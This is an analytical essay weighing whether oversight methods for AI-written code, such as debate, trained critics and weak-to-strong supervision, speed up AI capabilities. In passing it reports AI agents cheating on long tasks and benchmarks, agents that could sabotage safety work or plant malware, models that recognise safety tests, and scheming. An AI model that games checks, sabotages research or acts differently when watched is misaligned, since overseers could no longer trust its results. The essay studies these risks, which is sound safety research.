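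The second component is much weaker, and Epoch AI calls it borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they do well at tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work, but badly at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness". Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic focused on coding agents, and that this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is some evidence that coding can improve separately. But none of the benchmarks with large weights in this component is a conventional programming test, so it may reflect skill at working through long tasks more than skill at code. The newest models at either end of the scale were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and later models may differ.

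Benchmark correlations could make skills look more closely linked than they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark has sparse data spread over many years, because models released years apart differ in almost every skill. Comparing models released in the same month would better show whether coding skill is separable from other skills.

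A bigger difficulty is that correlations between scores across finished models do not show how using one method to improve one skill affects the others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on most tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" one, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. Both would produce similar tables of scores. Heavy spending on specialised training data suggests the contingent world, since developers would need less of this data if every skill improved together, but gains from it might still spread from one task to another.

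Some techniques improve models on more than one kind of task. Asking a model to think step by step improved answers to many kinds of problem and helped inspire models that reason at length before they reply. Training on logic puzzles has also improved results on unrelated mathematics tests. An oversight method that rewards careful reasoning about code could plausibly improve reasoning on other tasks too.

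It takes only a little spread to make coding look less special. Suppose that a one-point gain in either coding or summarising brings *t* points in the other. With the invented weights of 5 and 0.5, the risk from a one-point gain is

coding method: 5 + 0.5*t*

summarising method: 0.5 + 5*t*

If *t* is 0, the coding method is ten times as risky as the other. If *t* is 0.1, meaning a tenth of each gain carries over, it is about five times as risky. At 0.5 it is less than twice as risky, and at 1 the two methods are equally risky.

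The reply is that this makes summarising riskier without making coding any safer, because a general gain includes a coding gain, with the same consequences for AI research and hacking. If skills always rose together, the objection would defeat the claim that coding deserves more caution than other domains, and the sensible response would be to take more care over side effects in every domain. Current evidence doesn't show this. Coding scores correlate strongly but imperfectly with other scores, and a table of correlations can't give the value of *t* for an oversight method. The objection therefore reduces how much extra caution coding deserves, by an amount that probably varies from method to method.

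### Judgement may be scarcer than code

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether an odd result means anything, and they have no known right answers to check those decisions against. If this judgement is now the main limit on progress, an oversight method that improves it could speed up research much more than faster coding, which will help only a little.

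Oversight researchers are aiming at this kind of task. In his reply to Ngo, Marks gives the example of asking an AI system to investigate an incident and write a report that accurately conveys what happened. No test can score such a report. Ngo thinks scalable oversight for tasks like this could be the next big bottleneck in AI capabilities. He expects most of the resulting methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones. If so, the capability gain would outlast the safety benefit. If researchers develop a debate method on code, its largest side effect might come later, from applying it to research proposals.

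Some safety researchers want to improve this kind of judgement deliberately, because they think alignment research depends more on conceptual and philosophical reasoning than capabilities research does, so better reasoning would help safety more. That may be true of philosophy in a narrow sense. But current AI systems are poor at both alignment and capabilities research for many of the same reasons, including weak reasoning about messy problems, and training a model to be good at philosophy would probably also make it better at messy problems in general. People could hand alignment research over to AI systems only if the systems were both skilled and trusted, and companies are likely to develop the skill by default sooner than the trustworthiness. On this view, working on trustworthiness directly is the safer choice.

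The objection is a good reason to worry about side effects on judgement, but it does not show that side effects on code are harmless. It concerns only AI research, and coding's high weight also comes from hacking. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so a lack of judgement on unanswerable questions matters less there. Even without the AI research part of coding's invented weight, the hacking part would still be four times the weight of summarising. Coding might, however, have a lower weight than judgement.

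The objection that judgement is the scarce skill also conflicts with the objection that skills rise together. If gains always spread, better coding would bring better judgement, and it would make no sense to call one dangerous and the other safe. Anyone who believes judgement is the scarce skill must therefore believe that skills are at least partly separable, and the case for special caution about coding depends on the same assumption.

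The objection is a reason to worry less about coding's effect on AI research, and perhaps more about judgement, but it refutes only the claim that coding is the single most dangerous side effect. It is also a reason to doubt that "code" is the right category. A better reward for short programs with reliable tests improves a skill that developers already know how to train. Deciding whether a large system is well designed takes judgement, even though the result is code. So does reviewing a large codebase for security flaws, which also carries the hacking risk.

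## The case that overseeing code is worth its side effects

AI systems will do AI research mainly by writing and running code, so a method that helps people supervise code also helps them supervise the research. Defenders of such methods can accept that better AI coding is dangerous and that oversight research brings it sooner, but still think the methods are worth developing. Their case depends on how much harm unchecked research code could do, and on whether better coding helps safety work as much as it helps the rest of AI development.

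### How a flaw in research code spoils a safety result

Suppose researchers want to compare two methods of weak-to-strong supervision, and an AI agent writes the code for the experiment. The numbers are invented and, as in the earlier example, the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. Under method A, the strong model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 wrongly, and the scoring program cannot read the other 100 answers. Those should count as failures, which makes the score 75% and the performance gap recovered 0.5. But the agent's program skips unreadable answers, so it divides 750 by 900 and reports a score of 83% and a gap recovered of 0.78. Under method B, the model answers 780 questions correctly and all its answers are readable, so the program correctly reports a gap recovered of 0.6. The researchers therefore adopt A and abandon B, although B is better.

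The program would pass most of the tests people would think to write. It gives 100% when every answer is right, 0% when every answer is wrong, and it loads the data without crashing. A test with unreadable answers would expose the flaw, but only someone who had thought of that case would write it. If the AI agent that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may well overlook the case again. The instruction "measure accuracy on the test questions" fits both the right program and the wrong one, and a more careful specification would help only if its author had foreseen the problem. Researchers often discover what they should have specified only when the data turn out to be lopsided or a result looks odd. Software can check some mathematical proofs mechanically, but most AI safety research is experimental.

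Automated search can make the error worse. If an agent tries a hundred variants of method A and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to favour variants that produce unreadable text on the hardest questions, since skipping those questions raises the score. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Researchers may miss the mistake because people look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing than when it is good.

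In capabilities research, researchers often discover such a mistake fairly soon, when the new training method produces a disappointing model. But if a company uses method A to supervise a powerful model and wrongly concludes that the model is safe, it may learn of the mistake only from what the model does after release.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents' work on long tasks is unreliable in this way. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate. SpecBench, a coding benchmark, compares an agent's results on the tests used to validate its work with its results on hidden tests. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code. Most of the gap came from mishandled edge cases and interactions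 between features, and a smaller part came from deliberate exploits. Newer models generally cheat less on any given benchmark, but people also give them longer and harder tasks, so it is unclear whether the problem is shrinking in practice.

Some flaws in AI-written code might be deliberate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that AI agents could sabotage safety efforts, or plant malware in a developer's own systems through changes that are hard to notice and hard to reverse. A reviewer who misses an accidental scoring error would probably also miss one that an AI system had tried to hide.

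### More research than people can read

A competent programmer who read the scoring program closely could find the skipped answers. Reviewing research code of this kind doesn't yet take superhuman skill, but it takes a lot of time, and companies are moving away from having people read code at all. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which people stop reviewing the code and instead improve the instructions and background information they give the model.

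Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far the output of automated researchers could exceed what people can read. The estimate assumes 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and 1,000 people who read full time:

agents: 10,000 × 1,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

readers: 1,000 × 250 words a minute × 2,400 minutes a week ÷ 7 ≈ 10⁸ words a day

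The agents produce about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the ratio reaches about a million by September 2030.

These agents are fast and never idle, and much of their output would be reasoning and failed attempts that nobody needs to read. Even if they worked at a tenth of the speed and only one token in a hundred mattered, they would still produce ten times as much as 1,000 people could read. Lermen adds that people watching a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking it after the first few rounds go well, and that false alarms make them more complacent.

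People would therefore need AI systems to read most of the work and pass on the parts that deserve attention. They would have to trust these overseers, and Lermen points out that producing a trustworthy overseer is itself a goal of alignment research. Code is one of the better areas for tackling this circular problem, because tests settle some questions reliably and human experts can check a sample of the overseer's verdicts. An oversight method that works on research code would also be useful in practice, because it would catch important errors that ordinary tests often miss.

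A company could instead require people to understand the most important code before relying on its results. This would limit automated research to a pace people can follow, which some safety researchers would welcome, and it would not make models more capable. But a company in a close race would probably not follow this rule unless its rivals did too.

The need to review code is a more direct reason to build critics than to use their verdicts to train better programmers. A better programmer makes fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to find the remaining ones, which may be subtler.

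### Usefulness as the purpose

Some people think the main reason to work on scalable oversight is to make AI systems more useful. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Zach Stein-Perlman shared an explanation of debate by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah described debate as a family of procedures for training AI systems on any task where the system must produce an output from an input, including answering questions and acting as an agent.

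One participant in the discussion gave three reasons for wanting a better reward signal. The first is that a flawed reward might lead a model to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while appearing cooperative. The participant thought flawed rewards increase this risk, but not overwhelmingly. The second is that a model might do something catastrophic simply because it scored well on the flawed reward. But earlier models would probably have exploited similar flaws with milder results, so developers would have had some warning. The third is that a model which exploits its reward is less useful than it could have been. The participant considered fixing this the most important way for scalable oversight research to do good.

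On this view, better coding is the purpose of the research, not a side effect. That makes the work easy to motivate but harder to defend on safety grounds, because the benefit and the danger both come from models getting better at coding. Its defenders have to explain why this improvement would help safety more than it helps other work.

A respondent in the same discussion offered one such explanation. Better training can produce a given level of competence from a smaller model, which may be less likely to scheme. But a company would get a safer model only if it chose to build a smaller one, and it could instead keep the model the same size and sell the extra competence. The respondent was also less sure that flawed rewards have only a modest effect on scheming.

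### Which skills to bring forward

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a company in such a rush that it has to defer to its AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing risks and deciding strategy. They propose that safety researchers favour skills that bring forward the date when AI systems can fully automate safety work, relative to the dates of more dangerous milestones.

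Doing so would give these systems more time to deal with risks before the risks arrive. The company could also hand over to a less capable system, which Greenblatt and Stastny think is less likely to be a schemer. The quantity to increase is

window = date of the dangerous milestone − date of automated safety work

If a gain in some skill brings automated safety work forward by *a* months and the dangerous milestone by *b* months, the window grows by *a* − *b* months. The gain passes the test when *a* is larger than *b*.

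General coding ability probably fails this test. AI systems can't fully automate safety work until they have every skill it requires, so the date of full automation depends on the skill they acquire last. Redwood Research lists skills that are likely to come late, including research on messy conceptual questions and sound judgement where feedback is poor. Suppose AI systems will code well enough for safety work in two years but will lack the judgement for it until year five, and the dangerous milestone comes in year six. If an oversight method brings good coding forward by six months, automated safety work still starts in year five. If the better coding also speeds up AI research enough to bring the milestone forward by two months, the time available for automated safety work before the milestone shrinks from 12 months to 10.

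Faster AI research might also bring better judgement sooner. If judgement also arrives two months earlier, the window stays at 12 months but opens sooner. Better coding would widen the window only if the extra research brought judgement forward by more than it brought the dangerous milestone forward. That could happen if safety teams directed the research, but companies have stronger reasons to use it for other purposes.

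Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to solve many of the problems that show up on short, easily checked tasks. They worry that AI systems may become specialised in AI research and a few profitable trades, and that these skills may carry over little to safety work until the systems are extremely capable. They think making AI systems more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress. They also think it usually isn't worth a safety researcher's effort, though it might be worthwhile late in a fast takeoff if nothing else would remove an obstacle.

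Some narrow coding skills have a better chance of passing. Redwood Research is open to improving a narrow skill far beyond human level if this helps safety work more than it raises risk. Its example is writing proofs for a safety programme that relies on formal mathematics. Another such skill could be noticing when an experiment doesn't measure what its author intended. Safety researchers badly need this skill because they have few other ways to discover the error. Capabilities researchers would want it for their own experiments too, so it would pass only if it helped them less.

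Greenblatt and Stastny list scalable oversight as one way to improve the feedback models get in training. But they doubt it can make human review much faster in every important field, because people might need many months or years to check several years' worth of conceptual work. Most research code is easier to check than such conceptual work, so overseeing code is more feasible, but success there would leave the hardest part of the handover unsolved.

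### Plausible but wrong

Greenblatt and Stastny try to separate skills that mainly help safety from skills that mainly add danger. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, the safety researcher Abram Demski (2025) argues that safety and capabilities researchers share an interest in making AI systems produce fewer answers that look right but are wrong, often called "slop".

Demski starts from a scenario by another safety researcher, John Wentworth, in which nobody schemes. A company asks its AI system how to control a far more capable successor. The system gives a convincing but mistaken answer, the company's safety team misses the mistake, and the company builds the successor.

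Code can mislead people in the same way. Demski describes a developer who tried an AI tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The first few simple examples seemed like magic, but over several hours the developer lost enthusiasm, and it became clear that the tool worked best on the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to keep impressing users for weeks, then for months or years. His own experience was with models that are now long out of date, which wrote mathematical proofs that quietly assumed what they were supposed to prove. More recently, Greenblatt has written that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at actually doing it.

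Code oversight addresses the problem of models being rewarded for wrong programs that look right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, its wrong programs became harder for people to recognise. A better judge would have withheld the reward for those programs. Companies have commercial reasons to fix this, and safety researchers want to fix it because they may otherwise accept a false solution to a problem where a mistake could do serious harm.

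Demski concludes that research that looks like capabilities work might be worth doing, and even publishing. He admits that this would probably speed up AI progress, and illustrates the choice by imagining a method that makes a language model apply what it knows consistently. If its inventors keep it secret, a later model persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures. If they publish it, progress is faster, but the later model assesses its own safety proposals realistically. Demski concedes that no real method is likely to be this powerful. He would accept less time before dangerous AI arrives in return for a better chance of surviving it.

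A commenter objected that an AI system prone to slop is just a weak one, whose ideas for improving itself should fail as often as its ideas about safety. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model in the short run, so they discard ideas that visibly fail. But they may keep a change whose harm takes years to appear. An AI system could therefore be good enough to help build its successor while giving bad advice about whether the successor is safe.

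Other commenters disagreed about how much the work speeds up safety-relevant skills compared with dangerous ones. One had in mind work that brings safety-relevant skills forward by three days and dangerous ones by one day. Another thought the ratio was one to one, because both kinds of research share the same bottleneck.

### Whether safety teams would use the gain

The most serious objection in that discussion is that capabilities researchers would use more reliable AI systems just as much as safety researchers would. The gap between safety and capabilities would then stay the same or widen, and everyone would have less time.

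A simple calculation shows when this objection succeeds. If capabilities teams work faster, a dangerous level of AI arrives proportionately sooner. The amount of sound safety work that gets done before then is

sound safety work ∝ (safety speed-up × share of safety results that are correct) ÷ capabilities speed-up

If both groups become 30% faster, safety teams complete the same amount of work before capabilities reach a given level, but in less time. If capabilities teams become 30% faster and safety teams 20% faster, safety teams complete about 8% less work by that point.

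Lermen agrees that automation may favour capabilities research because its results are easier to measure, and adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a safety test. Even flawless experiment code would not prevent this. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%.

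Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research give a reason to expect the opposite. They think that improving AI systems' alignment and judgement depends more on thinking, and less on computing power, than capabilities research does. Cheap AI labour could therefore help that work more than it helps capabilities research. Neither expectation is based on a direct measurement of how much a gain in coding ability speeds up each kind of team.

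The case for oversight looks stronger when the calculation includes errors as well as speed. Suppose 60% of safety results are correct, and better checking of research code raises this to 90%. Safety teams then get 50% more correct results from the same work, or about 38% more after the 8% loss from unequal speed-ups. Capabilities teams would make fewer mistakes too, but they would have caught many of theirs anyway when a new model performed badly. These percentages are invented, and nobody appears to know how many safety results contain an error that a good code reviewer would find.

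This answers the objection only if safety teams use the method on their own experiments. When a company uses an oversight method to train a better coding model, its capabilities teams can use the model immediately, even if safety researchers check no more code than before. To check its experiments with a critic, a safety team needs computing power to run it and time to investigate what it finds. Companies can provide both, and Anthropic has already used AI agents for alignment research. A company that uses the whole gain to speed up development takes on the added risk but gets little of the benefit meant to justify it.

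## How much oversight methods have improved coding in experiments

One premise of the case for special caution is that some oversight methods make AI models better at coding. Experiments support this, but the gains are modest, and most of the direct evidence comes from researchers who were trying to improve coding. Safety researchers have mostly measured whether a judge gets better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, which is a different skill from writing them.

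### Judging and writing

Elasky and colleagues had the same models solve problems and assess solutions. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems gave the right verdict on 76–91% of the solutions. These figures overstate the difference between solving and assessing a little, because a model that solves 70% of problems and approves everything it writes gives the right verdict 70% of the time. But for every pair of models in the study, the verdicts were more accurate than approving every solution would have been.

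A better judge can lead to better programs in ways other than supplying the reward signal in training. A user can ask a model for ten programs and keep the one the judge prefers, or ask it to revise a program after reading a critic's comments. Practice at judging other programs might also make a model more careful. Any of these steps can fail, so an experiment that measures only judging does not show whether the model's programs improve.

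### Better judges

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, is an early example. McAleese and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on code in which contractors had planted bugs. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, the paper reports a 63% preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports 63% as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques. It is unclear which comparison the figure refers to.

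The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat the critic, but these reviewers were the kind of contractors whose ratings OpenAI used in training. By the paper's rough extrapolation, a model without the critic's special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs.

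The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by searching over 28 candidate critiques for each program, but they did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training. People working with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone, but OpenAI noted that trainers sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about an imaginary bug.

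OpenAI's published example, the file-opening function, comes from a 2022 study of whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. CriticGPT's comment on the function shows that the critic could find a security flaw, but one example can't show how often it did.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build similar critics into its rating process, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved ratings.

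Elasky and colleagues trained nothing at all. They tested how well a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to 976 competition programming problems. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own solution. In debate, a critic could disagree with it. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising correct programs and recognising wrong ones. For each of these two classes,

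F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For wrong programs, a hit is a wrong program the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct program it rejects, and a miss is a wrong program it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct programs.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 programs are correct. A judge that approves all of them is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct programs but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A second judge approves 60 of the correct programs and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, so it is right 80% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.76. Accuracy has risen by 10 points and macro-F1 by 35, so a gain in one can't be compared directly with a gain in the other.

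Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points when a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters judged one with 122 billion. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in the baseline and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more robust estimate. Two other pairs of models showed no significant change on code (+1.4 and −0.2 points). For the pair that improved, using a second advocate instead of the critic did not help the judge significantly, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain.

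Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic had almost no advantage over the unaided judge. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the successful judge had worked through the problem itself at least 97% of the time when a critic was present. One of the unsuccessful judges did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The study covers five pairs, including two that worked on logic puzzles, so Elasky and colleagues call the rule about when debate helps a hypothesis.

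In the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's. A company that only wanted a better coding reward could use the critic's verdicts without the weaker judge. The weaker judge matters for safety because it stands in for people who supervise a more capable system. Debate may improve coding little or no more than asking the strong model to grade code. This remains uncertain because Elasky and colleagues did not study training, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee better models.

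Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers did involve training a model on code, but the model judged solutions rather than writing them. A teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled solutions to programming problems as correct or incorrect, and a student model with 4 billion learned from those labels. The AI agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on chat, 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code result was about double what the human researchers' methods had achieved. In the earlier invented example, where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, recovering 0.47 of the gap would mean that the student gives the right verdict 74% of the time.

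The agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 of the gap on maths but made the results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that this method relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

The agents developed their methods on chat data. The researchers reserved code and maths for checking whether the methods worked elsewhere, because the agents found too many ways to cheat on those tasks. On code, the agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to find out which were correct. The researchers disqualified these entries, but the cheat shows why weak-to-strong supervision may add little to coding skill. Even a student that recovered the whole performance gap would only match a model trained on correct labels, which a company can often get by running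 tests. The method would add something new mainly where tests are weak or missing.

In Anthropic's production trial, on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full account it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, less than the best method. The trial used people's judgments of which chat answers were more helpful, so its failure is not evidence about code.

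### From better judgements to better programs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, measured both how well models wrote code and how well they judged it. They started with two copies of an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. One copy wrote a program, the other criticised it, and the first copy revised it. They trained only the critic, rewarding it when the revised program passed its tests. When used after training, the critic did not see any test results.

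On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the model writing the code solved 7.88% without help, 11.76% after one round of criticism from the trained critic, and 16.24% after five. The critic's macro-F1 for judging programs rose from 61.2 to 69.1.

The critic's training had two stages, and judging and writing improved at different times. In the first stage, the critic imitated critiques that the model had written with the test results in view. This raised its macro-F1 to 68.6, almost all of the eventual gain, but the writer still solved only 8.36% of problems after one revision, no more than with an untrained critic. The second stage, which used rewards for successful revisions, barely changed macro-F1 but brought most of the improvement in writing. The reason is visible in a simple sum:

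solved after revision = solved before + wrong programs repaired − correct programs spoiled

after the first stage: 7.88 + 3.52 − 3.03 ≈ 8.4%

after the second stage: 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 ≈ 11.8%

After the first stage, the critic's advice broke nearly as many programs as it fixed. The second stage taught it to fix more programs and break far fewer. Macro-F1 alone would have been misleading, because it improved most in the first stage.

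The largest relative improvement Xie and colleagues report is 106%, on the hardest benchmark, where the score doubled from a low starting point. Five rounds of criticism raised the average score across three benchmarks from 38.75% to 42.77%. The revised programs were also more likely to run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the share that did rose from 10.5% to 16.6% after one round.

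The writer never changes, so its gain disappears when the critic is taken away. A company could therefore keep the gain to itself by restricting access to the critic. If the improvement were instead built into the writer's parameters, releasing the writer would release the improvement too.

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice at judging programs can produce this second kind of improvement. They trained models on two types of exercise. In writing exercises, the model wrote a program and was rewarded according to the share of tests the program passed. In judging exercises, the model saw a problem and a program and was rewarded for correctly deciding whether the program worked. The researchers kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the mix of exercises. The table gives the average coding score of a 4-billion-parameter model.

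| Training | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| Writing exercises only | 45.7 |
| 20% judging, 80% writing | 47.2 |
| 50% judging, 50% writing | 46.2 |
| Judging exercises only | 44.5 |

A model trained only to judge programs wrote slightly worse code than one with no extra training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that it drifted towards assessing programs instead of writing complete ones. But replacing a fifth of the writing exercises with judging exercises raised scores 1.5 points above ordinary training, and 1.7 points for a model with 8 billion parameters.

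These figures are the most useful for estimating the side effect because they come from a comparison with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. However, they are small enough that chance could account for part of them. Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of a model to report, then included the LiveCodeBench score in the average.

Practice at judging did not make the model a reliable judge of its own finished work. When Ruan and colleagues had the smaller model write ten programs for each problem and judge each program 64 times, choosing the one with the most approvals did not improve the results. They think this practice helps a model while it is still reasoning about a problem. The critic that Xie and colleagues trained did help a copy of the model it came from, perhaps because its rewards depended on successful repairs and not just on correct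 verdicts.

A model can also judge a program by writing tests for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model to write both programs and tests. They rewarded it for programs that passed a set of existing tests, and for new tests that correct programs passed and wrong ones failed. Rewarding tests merely because correct programs passed them would have encouraged tests that almost any program could pass.

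They also worked out how the quality of tests affects the choice of programs. Suppose a model writes many tests and keeps the program that passes the most. The average advantage of a correct program over a wrong one, per test, is

μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

Here *p* is the chance that a new test is correct, *a* is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. The formula assumes that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. If μ is positive, the correct program almost always wins once there are enough tests. The number of tests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of μ.

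With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases μ from 0.2 to 0.425. This would cut the number of tests needed by more than three quarters. But correct tests are of little use if *a* is close to 1, as it is for the simple tests that the file-opening function passes.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 4,500 problems. They report that accuracy in writing programs rose by 5.3%. Accuracy rose by 9.0% when the models wrote 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and kept the program that passed the most tests. Both figures are relative to the models before training, so ordinary training on the existing tests might have produced part of the improvement.

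They then used the trained test writer instead of existing tests to supply rewards for another model, and reported competitive results. This is direct evidence that rewards from an automatic judge can make a model better at coding. It suggests that such a judge can replace existing tests, which could save money, but it doesn't show that the judge would work on tasks where nobody can write good tests.

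*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method in which a model creates its own exercises. The model plants a bug in an existing codebase, and an automatic check confirms that the bug is real and reproducible. The same model then tries to repair the bug, and its failed repairs become the starting point for further exercises. It learns from both planting and repairing bugs. McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to plant subtle bugs in order to improve critics, whereas this method uses the planted bugs to train a better programmer.

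### How large the side effect is

CriticGPT, the debate study and the automated alignment researchers were safety projects, and none of them measured whether a model became better at writing code. The work on critics, tests and self-play that trained models for writing or repairing code was meant to improve coding. Xie and colleagues aim for models to improve their own work, but they also present their critic's ability to help a stronger model as evidence for scalable oversight. Their impact statement identifies no immediate societal concerns that need specific attention.

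McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which is meant to help humans judge a model's answers, from self-correction, which is meant to improve the answers. The two differ more in purpose than in technique, since a critic that finds bugs can help a person rate a program or help a model revise one. The coding studies are therefore reasonable evidence of what safety researchers' methods could do if other people used them.

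Researchers with no stated safety aim published several oversight methods that improve coding in 2025, which supports the view that companies do not depend on safety researchers for them. But safety work had some influence. Xie and colleagues say they followed previous work in choosing code as their main domain, and they cite the CriticGPT paper, though we can't tell from a citation how much longer they would have taken without that paper.

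All of these coding methods used tests in training, to reward programs, to label them or to reward a critic. Their results therefore show how much critics and judges add when developers already have a good training signal. Where tests are poor, critics and judges could help more, because there is more room for improvement, or less, because the critic has nothing reliable to learn from.

It is also unclear how the gains change with model size. Xie and colleagues trained a critic with one model and also tested it with GPT-4o, a stronger programmer. Five rounds of criticism added 4.0 points to the first model's average score but only 2.3 to GPT-4o's. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gained more from an untrained critic than from the trained one. In contrast, Ruan and colleagues found a slightly larger gain in the larger of their two models, though both were small.

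Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which is used on a much larger scale than any of these experiments. But the number of code changes it handles does not show how much a model's coding improves when it learns from the reviewer's verdicts.

The improvements extended beyond code. Compared with ordinary training, Ruan and colleagues' mixture of judging and writing exercises added 4.0 points on logic puzzles and 1.5 points on coding, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues trained their critic only on programming, but it judged general-knowledge and mathematics answers about as well as some stronger models did.

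McAleese and colleagues got a similar result when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. A second rater without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. These results support the objection that coding gains often come with gains in other areas.

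Safety researchers could miss a coding gain even when they check for effects on capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on automated alignment research, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems such as deception and reward hacking. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. These checks protect against damage to the model, but they don't test coding, and a method that raised capabilities would pass.

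The best available estimate of the side effect is therefore the 1.5 to 1.7 points that judging exercises added to ordinary training. This is close to the 2-point gain in the earlier invented comparison of a coding method with a summarising method, and large enough for the argument about special caution to matter. But the estimate comes from one study of two small models. It would be risky to assume the same gain from debate or weak-to-strong supervision, which the safety studies tested only on judging.

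| Method | Effect on judging code | Effect on writing code | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on natural errors, according to the paper | Not measured | GPT-4 family; mostly short Python answers |
| Debate (Elasky and colleagues) | Macro-F1 up 14.0 points for one pair (7.3 with a simpler prompt); no significant change for two | Not measured; no model trained | 976 problems; models with 4 to 122 billion parameters |
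| Weak-to-strong supervision (Anthropic) | Best method recovered 0.47 of the gap; second-best made results worse | Not measured | Teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, student with 4 billion |
| Trained critic, unchanged writer (Xie and colleagues) | Macro-F1 up from 61.2 to 69.1 | CodeContests score up from 7.88% to 11.76% after one revision and 16.24% after five | Critic and writer with 32 billion parameters each; also tried with GPT-4o |
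| Judging exercises mixed with writing exercises (Ruan and colleagues) | No gain from choosing among its own finished programs | 1.5 and 1.7 points more than ordinary training | Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Joint training on programs and tests (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy up 9.0% when its own tests chose among 16 programs | Accuracy up 5.3% compared with no training | Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters; about 4,500 problems |

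## How far better coding speeds up AI research

The best estimate so far is that the side effect adds 1.5 points on coding tests. This gain affects AI progress only to the extent that faster coding speeds up research. AI companies now publish many figures on how their researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision. Most of these figures show how much work the agents do, but the case for special caution depends on how much sooner the research gets finished, which is harder to measure.

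### Where coding comes into research

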